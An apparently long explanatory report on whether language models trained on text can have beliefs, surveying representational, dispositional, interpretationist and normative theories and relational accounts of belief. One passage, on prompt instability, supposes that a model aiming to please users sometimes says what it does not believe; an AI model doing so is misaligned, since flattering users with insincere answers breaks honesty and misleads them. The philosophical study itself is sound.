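# Can language models trained on text have beliefs about the world?

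## The question and the systems it concerns

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on text that people wrote. When a user types "What is the capital of France?", a current model answers "Paris". A person who gave that answer sincerely would believe that Paris is the capital of France, but it is less clear that the model does. A talking doll with the right recording could give the same reply, and nobody would say the doll believes anything about France. Unlike the doll, a language model can also name the river that runs through the city, translate the answer into Finnish and correct a user who insists that the capital is Lyon. Still, a model trained only on text has never seen Paris or anything else. What more, if anything, would it need to believe its answers?

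### Belief, supposition and speech

Philosophers use "belief" in a more ordinary sense than the English word sometimes suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and people have almost none of them in mind at any given moment. In this report, a belief is a state in which a subject takes something to be true and is disposed to rely on it.

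A believer takes a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" express the same one. The reply "Paris" also expresses it when someone has asked what the capital of France is. People can also doubt, hope or fear that a proposition is true, so philosophers call belief, doubt, hope and fear "propositional attitudes".

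Some attitudes are easy to mistake for belief. A mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number, derives a contradiction and drops the supposition. A novelist imagines a France governed from Lyon and works out where the ministers would live. Both draw consequences from a proposition without taking it to be true. People rely on what they believe rather than on what they merely suppose or imagine, so the novelist would still buy a ticket to Paris if she had business at the French foreign ministry. Saying something differs even more from believing it, since people lie, recite and read aloud, and they believe many things they never put into words.

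So a model's answer of "Paris" does little by itself to show that it believes Paris is the capital of France. The case for belief would be stronger if the model also relied on that proposition in other tasks, such as planning a diplomat's journey or working out which city a French president lives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dispositions of this kind that philosophers have tied to belief, including surprise when the proposition turns out false and readiness to accept what follows from it. Theories of belief differ on whether such dispositions make up the belief or are only outward signs of it.

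Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is the strength of a belief, given as a number between 0 and 1. Someone about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, and a credence close to 1 that it will come down. If her credences are coherent, her credence in a proposition and her credence in its negation add up to 1. A language model also computes numbers between 0 and 1 at every step, but reading them as credences is risky because of what they measure.

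### How a language model is made

Millière and Buckner (2026) give the standard account of how language models work in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The numbers the units compute while processing an input are the network's activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. So if a model has a lasting belief about Paris, the weights must somehow carry it, and it would show up in the activations as the model answers.

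The network works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 129,280 entries, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The network turns each token into a row of numbers, then revises that row layer by layer based on the other tokens. Millière and Buckner use the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". Here, the revisions make the numbers for "it" reflect that the word refers to the class.

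Training begins with a single exercise. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.02 gets a penalty of about 3.9, and one that gave it 0.9 gets about 0.1. The program then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the penalty and goes on to the next piece of text. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. To generate text, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

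This training teaches the network to predict what the writer wrote, whether or not it is true. If enough people have written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training pushes the network some way towards "Sydney". It doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all a trained model does. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system, and it overlooks the later training.

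The exercise also shows that a model assigns its probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is". The other 0.2 need not reflect any doubt about Paris, because some of it goes to words like "a", "the" and "located", which begin other continuations, many of them compatible with Paris being the capital. Keeling and Street, whose 2025 work Millière and Buckner discuss, doubt that anyone can reliably infer a model's credences from its token probabilities.

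This first stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and poor at doing what people ask. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quiz questions often appear in lists. Developers therefore train the network further. They give it example prompts with good responses, which teach it the form of a conversation. They then have people rank alternative responses and adjust the weights to favour the kind that ranked higher. The aims include helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. At this stage, training can penalise an answer for being false, provided that the rankers notice the error.

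Many recent models go through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training leads the company's models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is also text, produced token by token like the answer.

### Bare models, assistants and agents

People use the word "model" for at least three systems, and the question about belief may have a different answer for each. A bare model is the network alone, which takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. It has no conversation partner or settled role, and it will continue a flat-earther's pamphlet as readily as an encyclopedia. A chat assistant is a network that has had further training and runs inside a program that passes it the conversation so far and displays its output. It writes as a fairly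 consistent character, usually a helpful AI system with a name.

An agent adds tools and a loop. The network writes a request, such as a web search or a command to run code, and other software carries it out and returns the result as new input. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the model can go on reasoning while a custom tool runs, but the developer's own application executes the tool. An agent asked for the capital of France could look it up. The belief, if there is one, might then belong to the network or to the whole arrangement of network, search engine and saved notes. Even for a plain chat assistant, the bearer of the belief, meaning the entity that would hold it, could be the trained network, one running conversation or the character that the network presents.

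A text-only model is a language model whose training data and inputs are all text, with no images, sensors or body. A few years ago nearly every well-known language model was text-only, but few of the leading systems of late 2026 are. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, accepts text and images but not audio or video, and produces only text, according to OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its tools include web search, a code interpreter and "computer use", which means operating a computer through its screen. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it promoted mainly for computer use.

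Other developers have also built models that handle more than text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input, text output and tool use for every current Claude model, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same capabilities for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Daws (2026) reports in *Mistral AI launches Large 4 preview ahead of open-weight release* that the French company Mistral has opened a preview of a model that handles images natively and has a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

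Text-only models are becoming the exception at the frontier, but strong ones still exist, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA's model card for the August 2026 version lists text as the only type of training data, and SemiAnalysis lists the model's input and output as text. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September, processes images as well as text, according to the hosting company DeepInfra.

A model trained only on text remains the clearest case for the question, because any beliefs it has about Paris came from words. It is hard to say how much GPT-6 Astra draws on other sources, since OpenAI describes its training data only as "diverse datasets". Pictures and tools may well change what a model's states are about, but judging that change requires first settling what text alone provides.

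### Formal and functional competence

All these systems are very good with language, and a sceptic may say that this skill is all they have. Linguistic competence here means skill at producing and continuing well-formed, fitting text, whether or not the producer takes it to be true. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use the language in the world.

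Formal competence lets an English speaker judge that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and write "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" although the noun nearest the verb is singular. It also covers oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues name four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and social reasoning. They also give an example of how a model could have formal competence but fall short in functional competence. It may use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, yet have trouble inferring, when told that the syntax is better, that the semantics is better too.

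Mahowald and colleagues distinguish language from thought mainly because of evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or reason logically. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and work out causes and effects. Language and thought are thus separable in humans, and the researchers warn against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking.

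They judged that the models of the time had close to human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The judgment about functional competence is now dated. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) noted marked gains in reasoning from later training. Millière and Buckner report growing success on competition mathematics that requires step-by-step proofs, alongside odd failures on simple trick questions.

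Hanna and colleagues tested whether the two competences are separate inside a model. They looked in five models for the "circuit" behind each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language region of the kind that brain research describes. When the researchers tried each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, which is some evidence of a divide. They also note that some neuroscientists dispute the brain research and question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

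When a model names the capital of France, formal competence explains why it produces a place name, but "Lyon" would be just as grammatical as "Paris". Producing "Paris" requires knowledge of the world, or something that serves the same function, so it belongs to functional competence. Linguistic competence in the broad sense covers both, because "Paris" is the fitting word as well as the true one.

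### Two arguments against belief

Sceptics about belief in language models tend to rely on one of two thoughts. One concerns the gap between words and the world. Millière and Buckner trace it to Stevan Harnad's "grounding problem" of 1990: nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since each entry leads only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar thought to language models in 2020 and concluded that training on text cannot teach meaning. The grounding argument carries the thought over from meaning to belief:

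1. A belief about a thing needs an internal state about that thing.
2. A state is about a thing only if perception or action links it to the thing.
3. A text-only model has no such link to things.

So a text-only model has no beliefs about things.

"Things" here means cities, dogs, people and anything else outside language. The argument leaves open whether a model could have beliefs about words, such as that "Paris" has five letters. It also does not cover models that take images or act through tools, unless it adds the premise that their links to the world are of the wrong kind. The argument requires an account of referential grounding, which is whatever makes an internal state about a particular thing in the world rather than about other symbols or nothing.

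The other thought concerns evidence. A doll's recording fully explains why the doll produces the word "Paris", and so the word gives no reason to credit the doll with a belief. The competence argument treats a language model's skill as the counterpart of the recording:

1. A model's output is evidence of belief only if belief explains the output better than linguistic competence does.
2. Linguistic competence explains all of a model's output.

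So a model's output is no evidence of belief.

This is similar to the warning from Mahowald and colleagues, but it goes further. They hold that models pick up a variety of non-linguistic capacities from text, and they do not claim that skill with language accounts for everything a model produces. The competence argument applies to any language model, whether or not it has a camera, and its conclusion is the more modest of the two. Someone could accept it and still hold that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, but she would need evidence other than the model's answer, such as its activations.

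## What makes a state a belief

Whether a model's activations are better evidence of belief than its answers depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have defended at least four views. On the first, a belief is something inside the believer, so activations are the obvious place to look. On the second, it is a pattern in what the believer does, and activations matter only because they produce that pattern. On the third, a believer is anything whose behaviour makes good sense in light of beliefs and desires. On the fourth, a belief is the kind of state that is defective when it is false.

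These views rarely give different answers about people. A man who believes that the bakery is shut has that information stored in his head, stays at home, acts as his neighbours would expect of someone with that belief, and is mistaken if the bakery is open. A language model might have some of these features without the others. All four views concern what makes a state a belief, which is a separate question from what makes it the particular belief it is.

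### Internal representations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept the representational view. On this view, beliefs involve representations, internal states that stand for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. In the standard example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for days. Then, while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, Kai tells her that garden snails have both male and female organs. Reading the fact left a representation of it in Kai's memory. The video prompted Kai to recall the fact, and the representation helped cause the remark.

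Belief requires more than a representation, since a novelist can imagine that France is governed from Lyon without believing it. The representationalist Jerry Fodor held that a representation must also play a belief-like role. It has to be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers say that such a representation is in the subject's metaphorical "belief box".

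Fodor also thought that these representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought", but other representationalists compare beliefs to maps. If a cartographer moves a mountain farther north, its distance from the coast changes too, whereas rewriting one sentence about the mountain leaves all the other sentences as they were. The representational view therefore doesn't require a believer to contain anything like a sentence, so it doesn't rule out neural networks just because their activations are rows of numbers.

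Fred Dretske put more weight on function. For him, an organism represents that P if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if P is true, and that part is in that state. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the direction of magnetic north slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. On Dretske's account, the bacteria therefore represent where the safe water is. He denied that they have full-fledged beliefs, which he thought require many such systems working together, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of exactly how rich this arrangement must be as a matter of terminology.

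Some philosophers apply the view to language models. In an abstract for the PhAI 2025 conference, Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon examine a position they call "representationalist folk mentalism". According to this position, having a belief or desire is a matter of having an internal representation with the right content, and language models have such states, or at least robust precursors of them. "Folk" refers to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want.

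Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into two requirements. A believer needs internal representations of the world, and it needs robust dispositions to act. On the first, they work through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The internal states carry information about the world, so that someone who knew the state could tell something about the world from it.
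- They help to cause the system's behaviour.
- The system reasons with them in ways familiar from folk psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- They arose through a selective process, comparable to evolution, that gave them the function of representing.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Training is the selective process, and the evidence that models carry information comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read facts from activations. They mainly consider theories that explain representation in physical terms, so a philosopher who thinks representation depends on conscious experience could accept all their evidence and still doubt their conclusion.

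A model that meets the first requirement presumably also represents false propositions it reads, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", so something must distinguish the propositions it believes from those it only represents. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that belief may require a model to tag claims internally as true or false and to use those tags when producing text. They consider the evidence for such tags unsettled.

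They leave the second requirement open. If an internal state shapes what a model writes under one prompt but has no effect under a slightly different one, it would be hard to argue that the state plays the role of a belief. Still, they think the question is easier for representationalists than for those who rely on behaviour, because researchers can inspect every activation in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

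### Dispositions to act, think and feel

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, as though it were true. What underlies those dispositions is secondary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and takes up football and Democratic Party politics. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if he has no brain.

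Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a version of the view that beliefs are dispositions "narrow" if it leaves out conscious experience and "wide" if it includes dispositions to have such experiences. Robert Stalnaker's narrow version defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

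Defining belief and desire together helps with the old objection that no single piece of behaviour goes with a given belief. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks an umbrella will help. Some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it, and an American who never travels may believe there is a church in Nice without ever acting on it. Chat assistants raise the same difficulty because developers train them to withhold some kinds of information, so an assistant's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is poor evidence of what it believes about nerve agents.

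In *Superficialism About Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel classes dispositional views as a form of superficialism, the view that whether an entity believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts about it. For a behaviourist, those facts are what the entity does and would do, including what it would say. Brain states and cognitive architecture matter only if they affect the superficial facts. Even an entity made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it could always act and react outwardly as a believer does.

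A superficialist can count more than outward behaviour, because "superficial" is a relative term. A dissection goes beneath the skin but is shallow compared with a DNA analysis. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Schwitzgebel's account of belief is wide, including dispositions to behave, to think and to have conscious experiences. Someone with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case, so a model with the right behaviour and inferences but no consciousness would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no argument in his work for preferring this account to a narrower one that includes only dispositions to behave and think. They add that people who met an advanced alien species could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious.

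Schwitzgebel also has a way of discussing language models that leaves consciousness aside. He writes "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that a model has if it shows a certain pattern in its outputs and inferences. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France, roughly, if it

- consistently outputs that Paris is the capital when asked directly;
- frequently does so when the point bears on something else it is writing;
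- rarely denies it or claims not to know it;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it and its other beliefs*, when they matter to the text, and comes to believe* those conclusions too.

The words "consistently", "frequently" and "rarely" make belief* a matter of degree, so an occasional slip doesn't count against it. The last condition requires more than a correct answer. A model that names Paris as France's capital in a quiz but sends a diplomat to Lyon to visit the French foreign ministry would not meet it. A text-only model can meet all the conditions without a camera or a body. A sceptic who accepts the competence argument could agree, but say that skill with language explains the whole pattern. She would dispute whether belief* amounts to belief.

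*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest willingness to ascribe beliefs to language models. It argues that belief, unlike conscious experience, can be understood as a metaphysically undemanding state, and that ascribing beliefs to a model need not imply that its mind is like a human one, just as ascribing beliefs to an animal need not.

The dispositionalist case for belief is strongest for agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with agents that ran on GPT-3.5. Each agent had a written backstory and a "memory stream", a file where the program kept plain-language notes of what the agent observed. The language model picked out the important notes, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which it could revise as things happened. One agent, whose backstory gave it the goal of planning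 a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their replies into the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's beliefs with sentences in its memory stream, because the agent acts on them. They conclude that every viable narrow dispositional theory implies that such agents have beliefs. The believer here is the language model together with its files and the program that connects them, because GPT-3.5 by itself had no record of whom the agent had invited.

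### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

For Daniel Dennett, something is a believer "in the fullest sense" if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He thus took this kind of predictability to be sufficient for belief, not just good evidence of it. Philosophers call this view interpretationism, and Donald Davidson was its other main defender. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

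Interpretationism is close to narrow dispositionalism, since both rely on behaviour and ignore the mechanism that produces it. An interpretationist, however, looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of all of a system's behaviour, and so attributes the two together. If a model answers "Lyon" when someone asks for the capital of France, it may believe that Lyon is the capital and want to inform. It may equally believe that Paris is the capital and want to mislead, or to supply a wrong answer for a quiz. One answer isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, but a long run of behaviour might be.

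Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a text-only model does too little to be interpreted in this way, because producing text is too limited a kind of action. They reply that people now do much of what they do in text, and that someone who spent their whole life typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses; if she refuses, neither gets anything. A GPT-3 version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to offer more when it became the proposer. The GPT-4 version did not change its offers, but after playing the proposer it asked for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning. The evidence is weak, because a model could also have picked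 up the pattern from the many texts that describe how people play such games.

Coding agents make a stronger case. They break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. If an observer assumes that an agent wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in a particular file, the observer can predict which file it will open next. Knowing only that the underlying network predicts tokens would not help the observer make that prediction.

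Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training creates tendencies that shift with the prompt instead of one settled ranking of goals. The first seems the least troubling, since employees also take many of their goals from someone else. The lack of memory depends on how developers build the agent, and a memory stream like Smallville's is one remedy.

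Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. If a system behaves as though P under one wording and as though not-P under another, attributing either belief to it does little to predict what it will do. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote in an earlier one. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the changes, in which case the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

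Either reply could be right, but if every inconsistency is attributed to a new believer or a lie, no behaviour could show that a model lacks beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore call for experiments on how far a model's strategies in games persist when the prompt changes.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also applied interpretationism to language models. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder gives a practical reason for describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Researchers study people at several levels, from neurons to observable behaviour, and everyday talk of beliefs and desires usually works well, even though it sometimes misses what is happening underneath. Wilder argues that if the same talk helps people predict what a model will do, it is worth using, and research on mechanisms can continue alongside it.

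David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for talking about a model's beliefs without assuming that they are real. A model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it. This is the interpretationist's test for belief, but here passing it isn't supposed to show that the model has a real belief. Dennett would have said that a quasi-belief already has everything a real belief needs. A representationalist could reply that the model may lack the right internal state. The two can still agree about a model's quasi-beliefs and predict its behaviour without settling whether it believes anything.

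### Truth as the standard for belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models' apparent knowledge doesn't show that they have beliefs. Knowing something involves believing it, but a model that seems to know that the capital of France is Paris may not know it. People can gain knowledge from things that have none, as when they learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed.

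They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs. Their test is the state's standard of correctness, which for a belief is truth. If someone imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective just because she isn't one. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if the extra confidence helps her in the kitchen.

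A base model, trained only to predict text, fails this test on their argument:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a base model's internal states is how well they help to predict the training text.
3. A false state can meet that standard as well as a true one.

So none of a base model's states is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues allow that a base model may contain a detailed and largely accurate picture of the world, but its accuracy would still be only a means to prediction. If its training text represented Sydney as the capital of Australia, a base model that did the same would be working as it should. Their argument concerns what the model's states are for, not everything the model can do, so it doesn't commit the redescription fallacy.

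Human beliefs might fail the same test. Natural selection favours creatures that leave offspring, so true beliefs spread among our ancestors only to the extent that they helped with that. If truth can still be the standard for human beliefs, then serving as a means to something else doesn't rule it out as a standard. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about representation: training a network to predict text may select for states that track features of the world, because tracking them is an efficient way to predict. A defender of the argument would need to explain why natural selection can make truth the standard for a state when selection for prediction cannot.

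Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change the function of a model's internal states. When people rate a model's responses and reward truthfulness, those states can acquire truthfulness as a goal. The same might happen if developers selected the original training text for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do, not on what it does by luck. A camera could also tie a model's states to the truth. They conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs, but that models with such training or equipment "might well" have them.

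They acknowledge a gap in the first route. Human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false. The gap is narrower when a program checks the result, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one or by running code the model has written. But such checks work better for sums and code than for facts like the capital of France.

The distinction also affects what counts as a fault. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people ought to avoid contradictory beliefs because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions. The internet contains many, so a base model that reflects them is working as intended, but the same contradictions would be a fault in a model trained for truthfulness. They call a toaster "arational" because standards of rationality don't apply to it, and a person with contradictory beliefs "irrational" for violating standards that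 do apply. If they are right, some later training can make a language model subject to standards of rationality.

Drawing on the literature on the norms of belief, Camila Hernandez Flowerman sorts views of belief into three types. The first denies that belief has any norms. The second, which she calls "mere constitutivist", allows a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. For example, it might be part of the concept of a belief that beliefs are correct when true. The third, normativism, makes a stronger claim about what the norm involves. She argues that if the second or third view is correct, language models, given their structure, cannot have attitudes like beliefs or intentions.

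Hofweber and colleagues attribute base models' lack of beliefs to their training, which developers can and do supplement. She instead attributes it to the models' structure. If she is right, rewarding truthfulness will not give a base model beliefs as long as that structure stays the same.

Much depends on what sort of norm belief involves. Schnurr (2017) evaluates several versions of the thesis that belief is essentially normative. One of them, "teleo-functionalism", is the closest to the reasoning of Hofweber and colleagues, who derive the norm from a state's function. Training can plausibly give a state a function. But a clock also has the function of showing the right time, and a slow clock has not failed in a duty. If a believer must be able to answer to the norm of belief, as people answer for their opinions, then a function is not enough, and it is much less obvious that training for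 truthfulness could make a model answerable in this way.

Both sides assume that belief has a special norm, which Papineau denies. He argues that accurate information is usually valuable because it helps people get what they want. For a historian it may be valuable in itself, but so are many other things that people devote their lives to, and Papineau sees no need for a kind of normativity peculiar to belief. If he is right, Hernandez Flowerman's argument and the one against base models both rest on a false premise. Training for truthfulness also wouldn't help to make a model a believer by changing the standard for its states.

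Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if she ought to give it up in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that she ought to do so only if she can. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay fixed after training. They answer that a model can still learn from what is in its prompt. If told that the French parliament has just moved the capital to Lyon, it can answer later questions accordingly. They concede that Helton's argument may rule out lasting beliefs stored in the weights. If it does, a model could believe that Paris is the capital while answering a question about it, yet have no such belief between conversations.

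### A thermostat, an encyclopedia and an actor

A thermostat contains a part that responds to the room's temperature and switches the heating on when it gets cold. On Dretske's account, the thermostat plausibly represents that the room is cold but doesn't believe it, because it has no network of learned representations and draws no inferences. Dispositionalists have more trouble excluding it, because it does act as though the room were cold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on narrow dispositionalist theories, even simple learning programs may have beliefs if they respond to changes around them in ways that promote their goals. A dispositionalist can exclude the thermostat by requiring a wider range of dispositions, including dispositions to infer. Dennett required that a believer's behaviour make better sense in terms of beliefs and desires than in terms of physics or design. A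 thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone who knows what it is for can already predict everything it does.

The thermostat is also a problem for defining belief by a norm of truth. A thermostat that registers cold in a warm room is defective, so its state seems to be subject to a standard of accuracy. If representing the world under that standard were enough for belief, the thermostat would have a belief. The norm may distinguish belief from imagination, but we need another theory as well to tell believers from instruments.

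An encyclopedia fails for a different reason. It has far more content than a thermostat, and its editors meant that content to be true, so a false entry is a defect. But only a reader can combine its entries on France and embassies to draw a conclusion, and on the first three views, nothing has beliefs without inference or action. Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that language models are similar, and transmit what people have written as a printing press or a photocopier does. They argue that a model's ability to write new sentences doesn't refute this idea, because new text may inherit its meaning from old text. Still, a model can combine information from several pages to answer a question that no single page answers, which an encyclopedia can't do.

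An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark speaks fluently and in character, but he doesn't believe it. A representationalist can say that he uses the thought only in performing, and a dispositionalist can point out that he gives his real name at the bank. An interpretationist can explain both by his wish to give a good performance. His pretence is also no worse for being false. Yet an actor playing a geography teacher may say that Paris is the capital of France and believe it, so performing doesn't settle what someone believes.

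Of the three comparisons, the actor raises the most trouble for language models, because a model can write as a flat-earther in one conversation and as an astronomer in the next. What an actor says offstage helps to show what he believes, but a model may have no equivalent of being offstage. The closest is its usual character as an assistant, which is also a product of training. On the dispositional and interpretationist views, the model itself has beliefs only if something in its behaviour stays the same across roles, unless each conversation counts as a separate believer. A representationalist can also look inside the model for a state that still represents the Earth as round while the model writes as a flat-earther.

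| Family | What a belief requires | How a text-only model fares |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An internal state that represents a proposition and guides inference and action | Representation present and stable role open, according to Goldstein and Levinstein |
| Dispositional | A broad pattern of acting and inferring as though the proposition were true; on wide versions, of feeling too | May fit the narrow versions; on Schwitzgebel's wide version, at most a borderline case if not conscious |
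| Interpretationist | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain better than physics or design does | Strongest case when it runs as an agent; instability is the main obstacle |
| Normative | A state that is defective if false | Possible after training for truth, for Hofweber and colleagues; impossible given its structure, for Hernandez Flowerman |

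## Belief as links among activators, things and words

None of these four families determines which belief a given state is. Suppose a model has a state that guides its answers about French cities. The state could be a belief about a city, that Paris is the capital of France, or only a belief about words, that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is".

A relational account identifies a belief by the links among its activators, the things it is about and the words that express it. An activator is whatever calls up the belief, such as a sight, a sound or a written prompt. The term is unrelated to a neural network's activations.

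Nobody seems to have published a theory of belief in exactly these three terms, so the scheme here is just a way to organize the topic. Its parts do have defenders, who disagree with one another on some points.

Philosophers have also long called belief "relational" in another sense. As Stephen Stich explains in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, "believes" seems to relate a person to what she believes. Some philosophers think what she believes is a proposition, an abstract object without grammar. Others think it is a sentence that her brain somehow encodes. On either view, two people can be related to the same item, as when a lecturer who believes that war builds character convinces his students of it.

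Stich illustrates the version with sentences by imagining that everyone has a tiny screen in the head. As on Fodor's view, the sentences on the screen would have to take part in the person's reasoning, so that "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" together made "Sven loves pasta" appear. Stich's picture doesn't explain what makes "Sven" on the screen stand for Sven. Links to things could explain that, so someone can hold that belief is relational in both senses.

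### Attributes, moves and files

In *Beliefs are object-attribute associations of varying strength*, Jong (2018) defends the idea that a belief is itself a link. Most social psychologists describe an attitude as an association between an object and an evaluation, such as between spiders and "bad". They define its strength by its accessibility, roughly how easily the object brings the evaluation to mind. Jong extends this account to attributes of every kind. On this view, believing that Paris is the capital of France means associating Paris with being the capital of France, and attitudes are one kind of belief.

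Jong also denies that a subject has to do anything further to endorse the association. If he is right, a language model wouldn't need the internal tags for "true" and "false" that Goldstein and Levinstein considered. But it is then hard to explain a novelist who has spent two years imagining a France governed from Lyon. Lyon and the French government come to her mind together very easily, but she doesn't believe the government is there.

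*Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), an article in social psychology, similarly defines belief as a probability judgment that links an entity to an attribute or outcome. Unlike Jong, it separates beliefs from attitudes, because it holds that only attitudes are evaluative. It also makes belief a matter of probability, which can differ sharply from accessibility. Many people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia think of Sydney first. For them, "capital of Australia" is strongly linked to "Sydney", although their credence that Sydney is the capital is close to 0. Hofweber and colleagues instead base their account of credence in language models on assent, through what they call the "Minimal Assent Connection".

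This account of the part words play draws most on Wilfrid Sellars. In 1954 he compared using a language to playing a game, and distinguished moves within the game from transitions into and out of it. Someone who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" makes a transition from the world into language. If she adds "So the match will be off", she makes a move within language. If she then says "I'll stay in" and does so, she makes a transition from language back to the world.

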